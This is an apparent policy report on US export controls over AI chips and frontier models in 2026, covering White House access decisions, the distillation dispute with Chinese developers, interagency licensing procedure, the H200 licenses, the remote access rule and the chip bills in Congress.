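Citing two people familiar with the matter, CNBC reported on July 17 that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The White House had just launched Gold Eagle, a program to find and fix software flaws with private companies. One person told CNBC that the program would give the White House control over who could have new models. Developers would then need explicit government approval for the partners in programs such as Glasswing and Daybreak.

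A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government does not approve releases, that companies meet and test with it voluntarily, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

The denial is probably right about the law, since the June 2 order gives the White House no veto, but it is less convincing as a description of what had happened. OpenAI had just held back a model because officials asked, two weeks after Commerce forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Anthropic had also cut off SK Telecom as soon as the White House asked. A company in that position can refuse a request, but it has good reason to comply.

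*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects more strongly to the secrecy. Without published criteria, it argues, the White House could give one political party early access to a model before an election and refuse the other without anyone knowing.

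If this is a licensing system, it has been fairly lenient in the known cases so far. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited release. GPT-6 Astra is the first OpenAI model with what the company considers critical cybersecurity capability. It went to Daybreak customers on September 3, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), and was generally available through Amazon five days later. Such short delays should ease fears that officials will block releases, but they don't resolve the complaint about favoritism, because even a few days of early access to a strong hacking model can be valuable.

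### The position in December 2026

The administration finalized its voluntary framework for evaluating AI models in August. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it planned to share the details only with a select group of companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) says the plan would leave out cheaper open models. This would spare smaller developers some trouble, but anyone can download open models, so nobody can choose who uses them.

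The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. By then companies were eager to become "trusted partners" but did not know how the program worked (The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*).

According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord of voluntary safety commitments with the White House on September 29. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. These commitments mainly concern how the companies manage their models' risks and don't settle which foreigners may use the models.

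As of early December, developers decide who may use a model on general sale. Commerce has withdrawn its June license requirement, and no published export rule requires a license to give a foreigner hosted access. Developers also draw up the lists for early access to models with dangerous abilities, though the White House probably has an informal veto over partners it distrusts. A foreign company left off a list may never learn whether the developer or the White House excluded it, and it has no obvious way to appeal.

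Commerce could also repeat its June order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department acted through measures aimed at one company, which left the rest of the industry uncertain. A developer in Anthropic's position today would have no general rule to consult.

### The distillation dispute

Chinese developers have a particular reason to get around these restrictions, because they can train their own models on an American model's answers. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek was free-riding on American models in this way, according to Asia Times. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. Anthropic put the number of exchanges at more than 16 million, according to a Fudan University research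 center.

If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens, 16 million of them would total 16 billion tokens. That is plenty for the later stage of training, in which a developer teaches a model to reason, write code or use tools, though it is well under 1 percent of the text typically used in a large model's main training. At the $50 per million tokens that Anthropic later charged for Fable 5's output, 16 billion tokens would cost about $800,000. Producing equivalent training material independently would probably cost far more.

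Anthropic can count exchanges precisely, but it has to infer which laboratory was behind an account, and outsiders can't check the inference. It also competes with the companies it accused and used the announcement to argue for chip controls. More independent evidence came in November, when Reuters reviewed over 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by AsiaOne, reports that Chinese organizations are using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train their own. The documents don't prove that anyone used fraudulent accounts, but their authors had little reason to invent this kind of training.

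The two governments took up the dispute in July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model and Americans accused the company of distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" when Chinese companies carry out covert distillation on an industrial scale (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and added that distillation was widespread in both countries. CSET, a Georgetown University research center that translated the statement, calls it Beijing's first direct response to the accusations against Moonshot.

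The ministry is right that American companies also use distillation. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, said in July that it had used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its own model, Inkling. Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate, for instance when a developer makes a smaller and cheaper version of its own model. The cases differ in permission, since Moonshot releases Kimi K2.5's weights for others to build on, while Anthropic bars Chinese companies from Claude and says they got in by fraud. The documents that Reuters found make the ministry's denial harder to accept.

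Washington has so far threatened more action than it has taken. According to TechRadar, the administration came close to blacklisting DeepSeek over its alleged help to China's military and intelligence services, but the White House held back to avoid raising tensions. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, as of mid-October, the administration had not put any Chinese developer of open models on the Entity List over distillation.

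The Entity List would be a clumsy remedy. It restricts exports to the listed company, and a hosted model's answers are probably not exports in most cases. Listing DeepSeek might still scare off its suppliers and customers, including the many American businesses that use its models because they are cheap.

Anthropic has meanwhile tried to make copying harder. Distillers often want the model's step-by-step reasoning most, because it shows how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Zhou writes that in October Anthropic restricted users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which some had apparently done to extract that reasoning. An article in Just Security argues that such defenses won't deter Chinese laboratories unless the government also imposes sanctions or similar penalties. That seems likely, since a distiller who loses one account can open another, though each new obstacle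 makes copying slower and more expensive.

Distillation could also undercut the chip controls because copying an ability takes less computing power than discovering it, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). A developer that copies still needs chips to train its model and serve it to customers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

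### Chips for China, no models for allies

In June 2026, US controls on chips and models seemed backwards. BIS was licensing H200s for Chinese companies, which could use them to train strong models. Meanwhile, Commerce barred every foreigner from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so even a hospital in Oslo could not use them.

A defender of both decisions could argue that the models could do harm sooner than the chips. The buyer of an H200 needs thousands more chips, skilled engineers and months of work to produce a strong model, and by then American developers will have better ones. A model like Mythos 5 could help someone attack a hospital the day they got access if its safeguards failed. Washington also held back the best American technology in both cases, since the H200 was an older chip and the two models were Anthropic's newest. The ban on the models lasted only 18 days.

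This explains why a model might need faster action than a chip, but not why Commerce treated Norwegians the same as Russians. It could have been more lenient with friendly countries, as BIS is with chips. A Chinese spy can pose as a Norwegian user, but chip controls face a similar risk, since a smuggler can pose as a Norwegian data center.

Hosted access is also much easier to take back than a chip. Anthropic can see what a customer asks and close the account at once, while US officials cannot switch off an H200 in Shenzhen or see what it is being used for. If officials had ranked exports by how easily they could undo a mistake, they would have restricted hosted access less than chips.

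American developers didn't stay far ahead for long either. Five weeks after the June order, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which CNBC reported had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. K3 may have been weaker at hacking, and Moonshot probably didn't train it on licensed H200s, since hardly any had reached China. But it is an open model, so a foreign company that had lost Fable 5 for two weeks in June could now download a rival that no American official could withdraw. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) had warned that foreign buyers would learn from the order not to build their future on American AI. David Sacks, who had defended the order, called K3 "concerning" and warned that other countries would ignore American rules if the United States slowed itself down.

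Most likely nobody weighed the two decisions against each other. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi Jinping, and the June order followed a warning from Amazon.

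## Which agencies decide, and what happens when they disagree?

The Commerce Department issues the licenses and the rules, but the State, Defense and Energy departments may review any license application. A department that is overruled can appeal, ultimately to the president. New rules must pass a White House review, where other departments can delay or block them. In 2026, President Trump and his staff settled some of the biggest questions themselves and left the departments to argue over the terms.

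### From application to appeal

Once the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) registers a license application, its licensing regulation, *Part 750*, gives it nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse, send it back, or refer it to the other departments. Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that wants a denial must give its reasons and cite the statute and regulation behind them. If it fails to do so in time, BIS treats it as having no objection.

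When the departments disagree, the application goes through a series of bodies whose powers President Clinton set by executive order in *Administration of Export Controls* (1995). It starts with the Operating Committee, where officials from the four departments meet. It then goes to the Advisory Committee on Export Policy, made up of assistant secretaries, and finally to the Export Administration Review Board, made up of the department heads.

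| Who acts | How they decide | Days to appeal to them | Days to decide | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | First check | – | 9 | 9 |
| State, Defense, Energy | Each makes a recommendation | – | 30 | 39 |
| Operating Committee | The chair decides alone | Automatic | 14 | 53 |
| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Majority vote | 5 | 11 | 69 |
| Export Administration Review Board | Majority vote | 5 | 11 | 85 |
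| President | Alone | 5 | No limit | 90 |

Together, the stages give the government up to 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the president. Cases can take longer because the clock stops while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks on a foreign buyer, seeks assurances from another government, or waits for the applicant to accept proposed conditions. BIS's own description, *Operating Committee (OC)*, gives the chair's 14 days only as an average. An exporter can't use the order to sue over a missed deadline, because Clinton wrote that it created no enforceable rights.

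The procedure favors Commerce. The commerce secretary appoints the chair of the Operating Committee, who hears the other departments and then decides alone. Overturning that decision takes a majority on the next committee, where Commerce also has a vote. The 1995 order gave a vote to a fifth agency, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which became part of the State Department in 1999. With four votes left, State, Defense and Energy must all vote against Commerce to win, and the 1995 text has no rule for a tie. Appeals beyond that committee also require a letter from the head of the department that objects. A secretary of state who wants to stop a sale at that stage must therefore challenge a cabinet colleague in writing, and may have to appeal to the president.

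Some members of Congress have wanted to change this. *Behind The Curtain At Commerce's Operating Committee*, an article by the law firm Bass Berry, criticizes an amendment to the fiscal 2022 defense bill that it says would have let any one agency's view dominate. That worry is fair, although the chair's power already gives Commerce's view an advantage.

Decisions on the Entity List depend more on votes. According to CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces US trade regulations, the End-User Review Committee votes within 30 days of receiving a proposal. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to the same two higher bodies and then to the president. If a vote produces no majority in time, the case moves up automatically. "Is informed" letters, such as the one Anthropic received in June, bypass all these committees.

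### What each department tends to want

*Part 750* also lists each department's main grounds for reviewing applications. State and Defense are both concerned with regional stability, the heading under which BIS controls AI chips. Energy's main concern is nuclear proliferation. State and Defense are therefore the likely objectors to chip exports to China, but to outvote Commerce they would have to win over Energy, which has the weakest official interest in the matter.

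Commerce is usually the most willing to approve a sale. Much of its work is promoting American business, and exporters complain to it when they lose orders to foreign rivals. Defense tends to be the most cautious because American forces may one day face whatever a buyer builds, and it loses no sales by refusing.

State has mixed interests. It manages relations with Beijing, but it also asks allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to restrict their exports, which is harder while Washington licenses chip sales to China. Energy runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and some of the world's fastest supercomputers, so it has a good idea of what a large cluster can do. Treasury has no vote on licenses, but Secretary Scott Bessent has led trade talks with China, which gives him a reason to care how Beijing will react to a new control.

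These are only tendencies, and a determined secretary or a call from the White House can override them.

### The H200 licenses

Trump decided to allow H200 sales to China before BIS had changed its policy on H200 applications. In Bloomberg's *Trump Weighing Advanced Nvidia Chip Sales to China, Lutnick Says* (2025), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Trump was hearing from "lots of different advisers" and would make the final decision himself. Two weeks later Trump announced the sales on social media. Albergotti (2025), in *Trump says Nvidia can sell powerful H200 AI chips to China*, described this as a middle course between people who oppose all exports of advanced AI chips and people who fear losing the market to Chinese companies.

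In January BIS changed its review policy to match, and the applications went to the other departments. Commerce had finished its analysis by early February, but State wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against American security. Tanna and Mishra (2026), in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, attribute this to a Financial Times report that cited anonymous sources and that Reuters could not immediately verify. Chinese customers were delaying orders until they knew the terms. Sen (2026), in *Trump Approved Nvidia's H200 China Chip Sales*, adds that AMD was also waiting for licenses. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, thought State's concerns pointed to "real and significant" risks.

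A Reuters story published a day later attributed some of the delay to Nvidia. According to the source in Freifeld (2026), *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, the government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve a sale to ByteDance, but Nvidia had not accepted the conditions. One was a "know your customer" requirement meant to keep the chips from China's military. Nvidia replied, in The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*, that it was an intermediary between the government and the customers who would have to comply. This account and the earlier one can both be true if the departments had agreed to the sale but were still arguing about the conditions.

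Lutnick confirmed at a February 10 hearing that Commerce and State had worked out the license terms together, and he said Nvidia "must live with" them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

In March officials were still discussing a cap of 75,000 H200 chips per Chinese buyer, and AMD's comparable chips would have counted toward it, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). By mid-May Commerce had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had received any, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The licenses allowed up to about 750,000 chips in total, not far from the nearly 900,000 that a House committee later counted. In April Lutnick had blamed the delay on Beijing, while sources cited by The Standard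 blamed disagreements in both countries over the terms.

State's objections probably delayed Nvidia by some weeks and led to tighter conditions, but there is no sign that they ever endangered the sale. One reason is that appeals end with the president, and Trump had already announced his decision, so State could only bargain over the details. Trump himself went from banning the H20 to offering the much stronger H200, and the departments' dispute came after that.

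### The backlog at BIS

Most applications are far more routine, and exporters' main complaint about them is the wait. In fiscal 2023, BIS processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85 percent. In the first half of 2025, licenses for chips going to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days, according to figures the Semiconductor Industry Association, a lobby group, collected from its members. Both averages appear in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report from spring 2026 that drew on more than 20 people familiar with the bureau. The averages cover different sets of applications, so the wait may not have exactly doubled, but it clearly grew.

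Two of those people said that BIS processed about 25 percent fewer licenses in 2025 than the year before. Another person familiar with its operations, who defended the bureau, attributed this partly to a 43-day government shutdown and a 15 percent fall in applications. Together, these could account for the whole drop, since the shutdown took away about 12 percent of the year, and 85 percent of the applications in 88 percent of the time comes to 75 percent of the earlier total. But the shutdown came in the autumn, so it can't explain the long waits in the first half of the year. Bloomberg reported that soon after Trump took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and that the pause lasted for months.

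BIS has also lost many experienced staff. Its head count has fallen by 101, or 19 percent, since 2024. At least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licenses have left. In the unit that handles licensing and rules, ten of the twelve most senior posts have changed hands since the start of 2025. The bureau's budget rose by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money is for enforcement. The bureau's defender said that many of those who left were disgruntled workers who didn't want to change how they did their jobs, and that BIS aimed to have 100 more staff by July.

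Critics also blame Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS. Several people told Bloomberg that he insists on being able to review and veto nearly every license and has a computer system for doing so. His predecessors rarely looked at individual applications, and the regulations give his post, under secretary, a defined role only in appeals. BIS handles more than a hundred applications a day, so spending two minutes on each would take over three hours. He reportedly tells companies that complain about delays to call him. The same people said Lutnick often demands the final word as well.

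Commerce declined to comment. The bureau's defender called the account of Lutnick's involvement false and said closer control had not caused a backlog. According to people familiar with a February 2026 meeting, Kessler told staff that there was no pause in licensing and that the statistics showed no change, and some of them groaned. The defender disputes this account too. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended the closer control, praising the bureau's "nimble and hands-on approach" and saying the days of "rubberstamping" such decisions were over.

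A senior official has good reason to review an application to send 75,000 H200s to ByteDance, but less obvious reason to review one for a routine shipment to Canada. Even so, lack of capacity explains late decisions much better than it explains contradictory ones. It makes the policy less predictable mainly because a company that has waited for months can't tell whether its application will be approved late or has been quietly refused.

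### How departments can stop a rule

To change the policy, BIS drafts a rule, consults other departments, and, if the rule is significant, sends it to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's budget office. Clinton's 1993 Executive Order 12866 exempts most rules on military and foreign affairs from this review, but not rules on exporting non-defense goods. OIRA normally has up to 90 days to review a rule, and it can extend that deadline. It gathers other departments' objections and presses BIS to answer them. If the departments can't agree, the president can decide or ask the vice president to.

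Agencies do not vote on a disputed rule, and delay leaves the old rule in force. A department that could never outvote Commerce on a license may therefore be able to block a new rule by continuing to object. License disputes, by contrast, move toward a decision because silence counts as consent and the appeals eventually run out.

That is probably what happened to Commerce's replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. On February 26, 2026, OIRA's website listed a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation". On March 13 the site showed that Commerce had withdrawn it, without giving a public reason. *Washington Pulls the Plug on Its Own AI Chip Export Blueprint* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Reuters and Bloomberg, says the draft would have required foreign countries to invest in American data centers or offer security guarantees to receive at least 200,000 chips. A former official told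 Reuters that the withdrawal probably reflected conflicting views in the administration on how to dominate AI worldwide while protecting national security.

This is one former official's guess, but the timing supports it. Commerce had finished a draft, so a shortage of staff to write one was not the obstacle, and the review ended after 15 days rather than stalling. Trump may have intervened, but there is no public evidence that he did.

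The withdrawal left the Diffusion Rule on the books but unenforced for another eight months. Meanwhile, the administration set terms privately with individual countries. Nazak Nikakhtar, who carried out the under secretary's duties in Trump's first term, praised Kessler in the Bloomberg report for abandoning country-wide caps in favor of confidential conditions, as in the agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. She considers these conditions stricter. They may be, but outsiders can't check, and a data center company in Malaysia can't use them to learn what BIS would require of it.

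### Who wrote the November rule?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the remote access rule in Commerce's name in November, but its press release named two other bodies as the authors: the National Security Council, which is the president's national security staff, and the Treasury. It added that the drafting had taken place "at the direction of" the same two. The rule's opening pages mention neither as an author and refer questions to two BIS officials. Commerce had to issue the rule regardless of who wrote it, because the 2018 Act gives the department the power to license exports.

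This is an odd thing for an agency to advertise. BIS may have wanted exporters to know whom to blame for a rule BIS disliked, or it may have been crediting more powerful people, though the phrase "at the direction of" suggests distance more than gratitude. The White House may also have taken over the drafting because it thought BIS was too slow or understaffed.

The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* reported in August that a small group in the administration was working on the rule. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive a few days earlier. The scandal may have sped up the rule, but work on it had already begun. In November, The Information suggested that finishing the rule could help Commerce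 push back against its critics, although the press release gave much of the credit to others.

Here the president's own staff took over work that BIS would normally do, perhaps partly because the bureau lacked capacity. The episode also shows that Treasury does not always favor looser controls. It wrote the rule, which limits how many older Nvidia chips can be rented to Chinese companies in Malaysia. But on November 20, the day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that no further restrictions on sales of those chips to China were needed, the Associated Press reported.

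The rule could also weaken State's position in future. If State is likely to object to adding a country to the list of five, Commerce can consult the national security adviser instead, and it doesn't have to consult Defense or Energy.

BIS will have to process the applications, regardless of who wrote the rule. Data centers that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until February 17, 2027, to get a license. If BIS takes 76 days per application, its average for chips going to allies in early 2025, those data centers had to apply by December 3, 2026.

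## Why does the policy change direction so often?

The policy changes direction so often mainly because BIS can issue, suspend or stop enforcing a chip rule without a vote in Congress or a round of public comment, and because President Trump has been willing since 2025 to trade the controls for other things. Trade talks with China explain some of the reversals well, and lobbying by Nvidia probably contributed to others. The scandal over Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 had more effect on Congress, which in early December was close to writing some of the limits into law.

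These are the main changes since Trump returned to office:

| Date | Change | Direction | Explanation that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter | Unclear |
| May 2025 | Commerce says it won't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule | Looser | New administration |
| July 2025 | The administration lets H20 sales resume | Looser | Lobbying, perhaps bargaining |
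| September 2025 | BIS issues the Affiliates Rule | Tighter | Unclear |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser | Bargaining |
| December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales | Looser | Lobbying and bargaining |
| June 2026 | Commerce restricts two Anthropic models, then relents after 18 days | Tighter, then looser | None of the four |
| November 9, 2026 | BIS extends the suspension by two months | Unchanged | Bargaining |
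| November 19, 2026 | The remote access rule takes effect | Tighter | Scandal, for the timing |

### A new president

Presidential elections explain only some of the policy's changes in direction. Biden's officials issued the Diffusion Rule in their last days, and Trump's abandoned it four months later. But every change in the table, including the H20 ban and its reversal, came under one president. The two parties had also largely agreed on the aim. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) describes keeping advanced chips from China as a central objective from Trump's first term through Biden's.

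Khawam writes that the United States had long held that security controls were not up for negotiation, but that in 2025 the second Trump administration began to use them as a flexible instrument of trade policy. The change of president therefore helps explain why the controls became so easy to change, though it does little to explain why they were tightened or loosened in a given month.

### The Affiliates Rule and the trade truce

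The prediction from the bargaining explanation is more specific. If Washington trades looser controls for Chinese concessions, it should loosen them around the time of talks, and Beijing should make its concessions around the same time.

BIS published the Affiliates Rule on September 30, 2025, to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule covered any company that was at least 50 percent owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 percent of a chip distributor and another owned 25 percent, the rule covered the distributor.

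Six weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule from November 10, 2025, to November 9, 2026, after which it returns automatically (*One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2025). BIS estimated that the suspension would spare exporters 245 license applications. That probably understates the effect, since many sellers would have dropped a doubtful customer instead of applying. Caixin (2025), a Chinese business magazine, linked the suspension to the trade talks with Beijing.

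When the year ended, BIS delayed the rule's return until January 10, 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce, and China's moves support that reading. On November 9, the Chinese commerce ministry announced that it would extend the suspension of its ban on selling dual-use goods to 16 American entities by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). It did the same for its trade and investment restrictions on 11 American entities. Both extensions began on November 10, so they end when the American one does. The ministry said it was carrying out what the two sides had agreed in their eighth round of trade talks, held in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months*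 (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has never described this as a bargain. In 2025 it said it would use the year to keep evaluating the security and foreign policy interests, but it gave no findings when it explained the background to the extension. The security case for the rule is unlikely to have weakened twice on dates that happened to suit the trade calendar.

The H200 decision fits this pattern less well. It came soon after a meeting with Xi, which suggests it was a concession to him, but Trump asked for a share of the proceeds, and Beijing then told its companies to pause their orders. Khawam reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" and that China was holding out for more.

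### The Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, for their third summit of the year. BIS released the remote access rule three days before the meeting, and it took effect the day they met. An administration that put the trade relationship first would have kept quiet about chips that week. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agencies had helped draft the new curbs, sat beside Trump at the meeting.

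The summit did not change the chip controls. Trump did not withdraw the rule, and AI chips and export controls remained among the big disputes (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Accounts of the other outcomes differ. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the talks covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions, and that the leaders agreed to maintain the truce and set minimum guardrails for AI safety. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) says the leaders reached no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology. These accounts can both be right if the negotiators discussed tariff cuts without settling them, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) calls the tariff deal unfinished. Bessent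 said the two leaders also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The new rule may itself have been a bargaining move, giving Washington something to offer before the truce expires on January 10. But this explanation can't be tested if every new control counts as leverage and every dropped one as a concession. It is much more convincing where the two governments' moves match, as they did over the Affiliates Rule, than elsewhere. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told China Money Network that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions inside the administration, and that this gives them a reason to stay close to Trump.

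### Nvidia's lobbying

Chip companies always want to sell more, so their lobbying can explain why the policy loosens and why bills to prevent that have failed, but not why the policy sometimes tightens.

The best example is the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before exporting to China. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, offered it in the Senate as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defense bill (Congressional Record's *SA 3714* (2025)). The Senate passed it, but negotiators dropped it from the final bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, according to Khawam. It is hard to tell how much Nvidia's lobbying mattered, because Trump may have opposed the measure anyway, since it would have limited his freedom to make deals.

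In January 2026, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within two days, using strikingly similar words. The bill would give Congress a say in chip exports, and a House committee was days away from voting on it. Two of the influencers made the same typing error, using a lowercase L for the I in "AI". Several had ties to a public relations firm that had previously run undisclosed paid campaigns. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman who had introduced the bill, accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of using "paid minions", but nobody has shown who paid for the posts, and Nvidia has not confirmed any connection. The committee approved the bill 42 to 2.

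By September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the next defense bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They failed to get the provisions removed but may have succeeded in softening them. The ban on top chips in the current text lasts only 18 months, though its sponsors could also have made that concession to win Trump's signature.

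Other companies lobby in the opposite direction. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, supports tight controls, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared chip exports to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Nvidia has had mixed success even under a friendly president, and could not prevent the H20 ban or the November rule.

### Huang's resignation and return

BIS released the remote access rule on November 16, 2026.

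Officials had been working on a rule since at least August, before the scandal, and the lawyers at Wiley Rein called it "long-awaited". But the rule probably came out when it did because of the scandal. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that Huang's exit heightened concern about Chinese companies renting chips in Southeast Asia. The scandal may also have made officials bolder about what to put in the rule. Morrison Foerster found some of the changes expected and others not.

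The White House gave little sign that it had turned against Nvidia. Huang later disclosed that, while he was out of the job, Trump had called him twice. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. In Shenzhen, Trump played down the affair.

Members of Congress were much harsher. House members questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, before the Senate Banking Committee, he acknowledged for the first time that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China (NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026)). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A seller can follow the rules while its customers break them, so the legal question is what Nvidia knew about the smuggling.

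Several other points remain in dispute:

- **Alice Huang's role.** US officials accuse her of having links to Chinese intelligence. China denies it.
- **What Jensen Huang told her.** He told Congress that he had not shared sensitive information (Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*).
- **Whether he misled anyone.** In her opening statement, Warren accused him of lying to the public and to investors, and "perhaps" to regulators (Hendrix). Other lawmakers also accused him of lying about Nvidia's sales in China, according to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).
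- **What the administration knew.** The committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on December 17.

### The bills in Congress

The scandal mainly sped up bills that lawmakers had been working on for months. Banks had put the OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defense bill in July. Beijing objected that month, when three export control measures entered the legislation (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). By December the measures needed only the consent of Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, and he gave it on December 3. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) credits the hearing with raising support for them, but Scott signed off before it began, so the testimony can't have persuaded him, though the scandal may have.

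| Bill | What it would do | Position on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Dropped from the defense bill in 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months and give Congress power over other advanced chip exports | In the final House text of the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Make companies track their chips, to combat smuggling | In the final House text |
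| Remote Access Security Act | Let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet | Passed the House in January; the defense bill has a related provision |

Shepardson and Freifeld report that, according to McGuire, the related provision would require Commerce to license remote access to AI chips. The package also includes a weakened version of the MATCH Act, which would press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. The House could vote on the bill within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so attaching a measure to one is among the surest ways to pass it.

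The GAIN AI Act never became law, but part of it survived as a regulation. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) says BIS put the act's core principles into the January rule on the H200. That seems fair, since the rule makes exporters certify that American customers won't have to wait. But BIS can remove this condition at any time, which it couldn't do if the condition were in a statute.

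The US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) was much tougher when Banks and Warren introduced it in April. It sorted data-center chips into two classes and would have required BIS to refuse every license for the upper class. That class covered chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, including Blackwell. It also covered any chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips with high performance density. Nvidia could not have designed another chip to fall just below the limit, as it did with the H20.

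BIS would have had to notify two congressional committees 30 days before approving a license for any chip in the lower class, which included the H200. The H20 would also have been in this class, despite its low TPP, because its memory is far faster than the bill's threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second. BIS would also have had to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military or intelligence services, even indirectly. No official could honestly promise that about a large Chinese technology company, so these requirements would have come close to a ban.

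The April bill would also have canceled existing licenses and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a national AI strategy. Banks's July summary of the defense-bill version mentions neither provision. It describes certifications about American supply, existing end-user rules and unauthorized remote access, similar to what BIS already asks of exporters. By then Banks was presenting the bill as a way to write Trump's own policy into law.

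### What the midterms change

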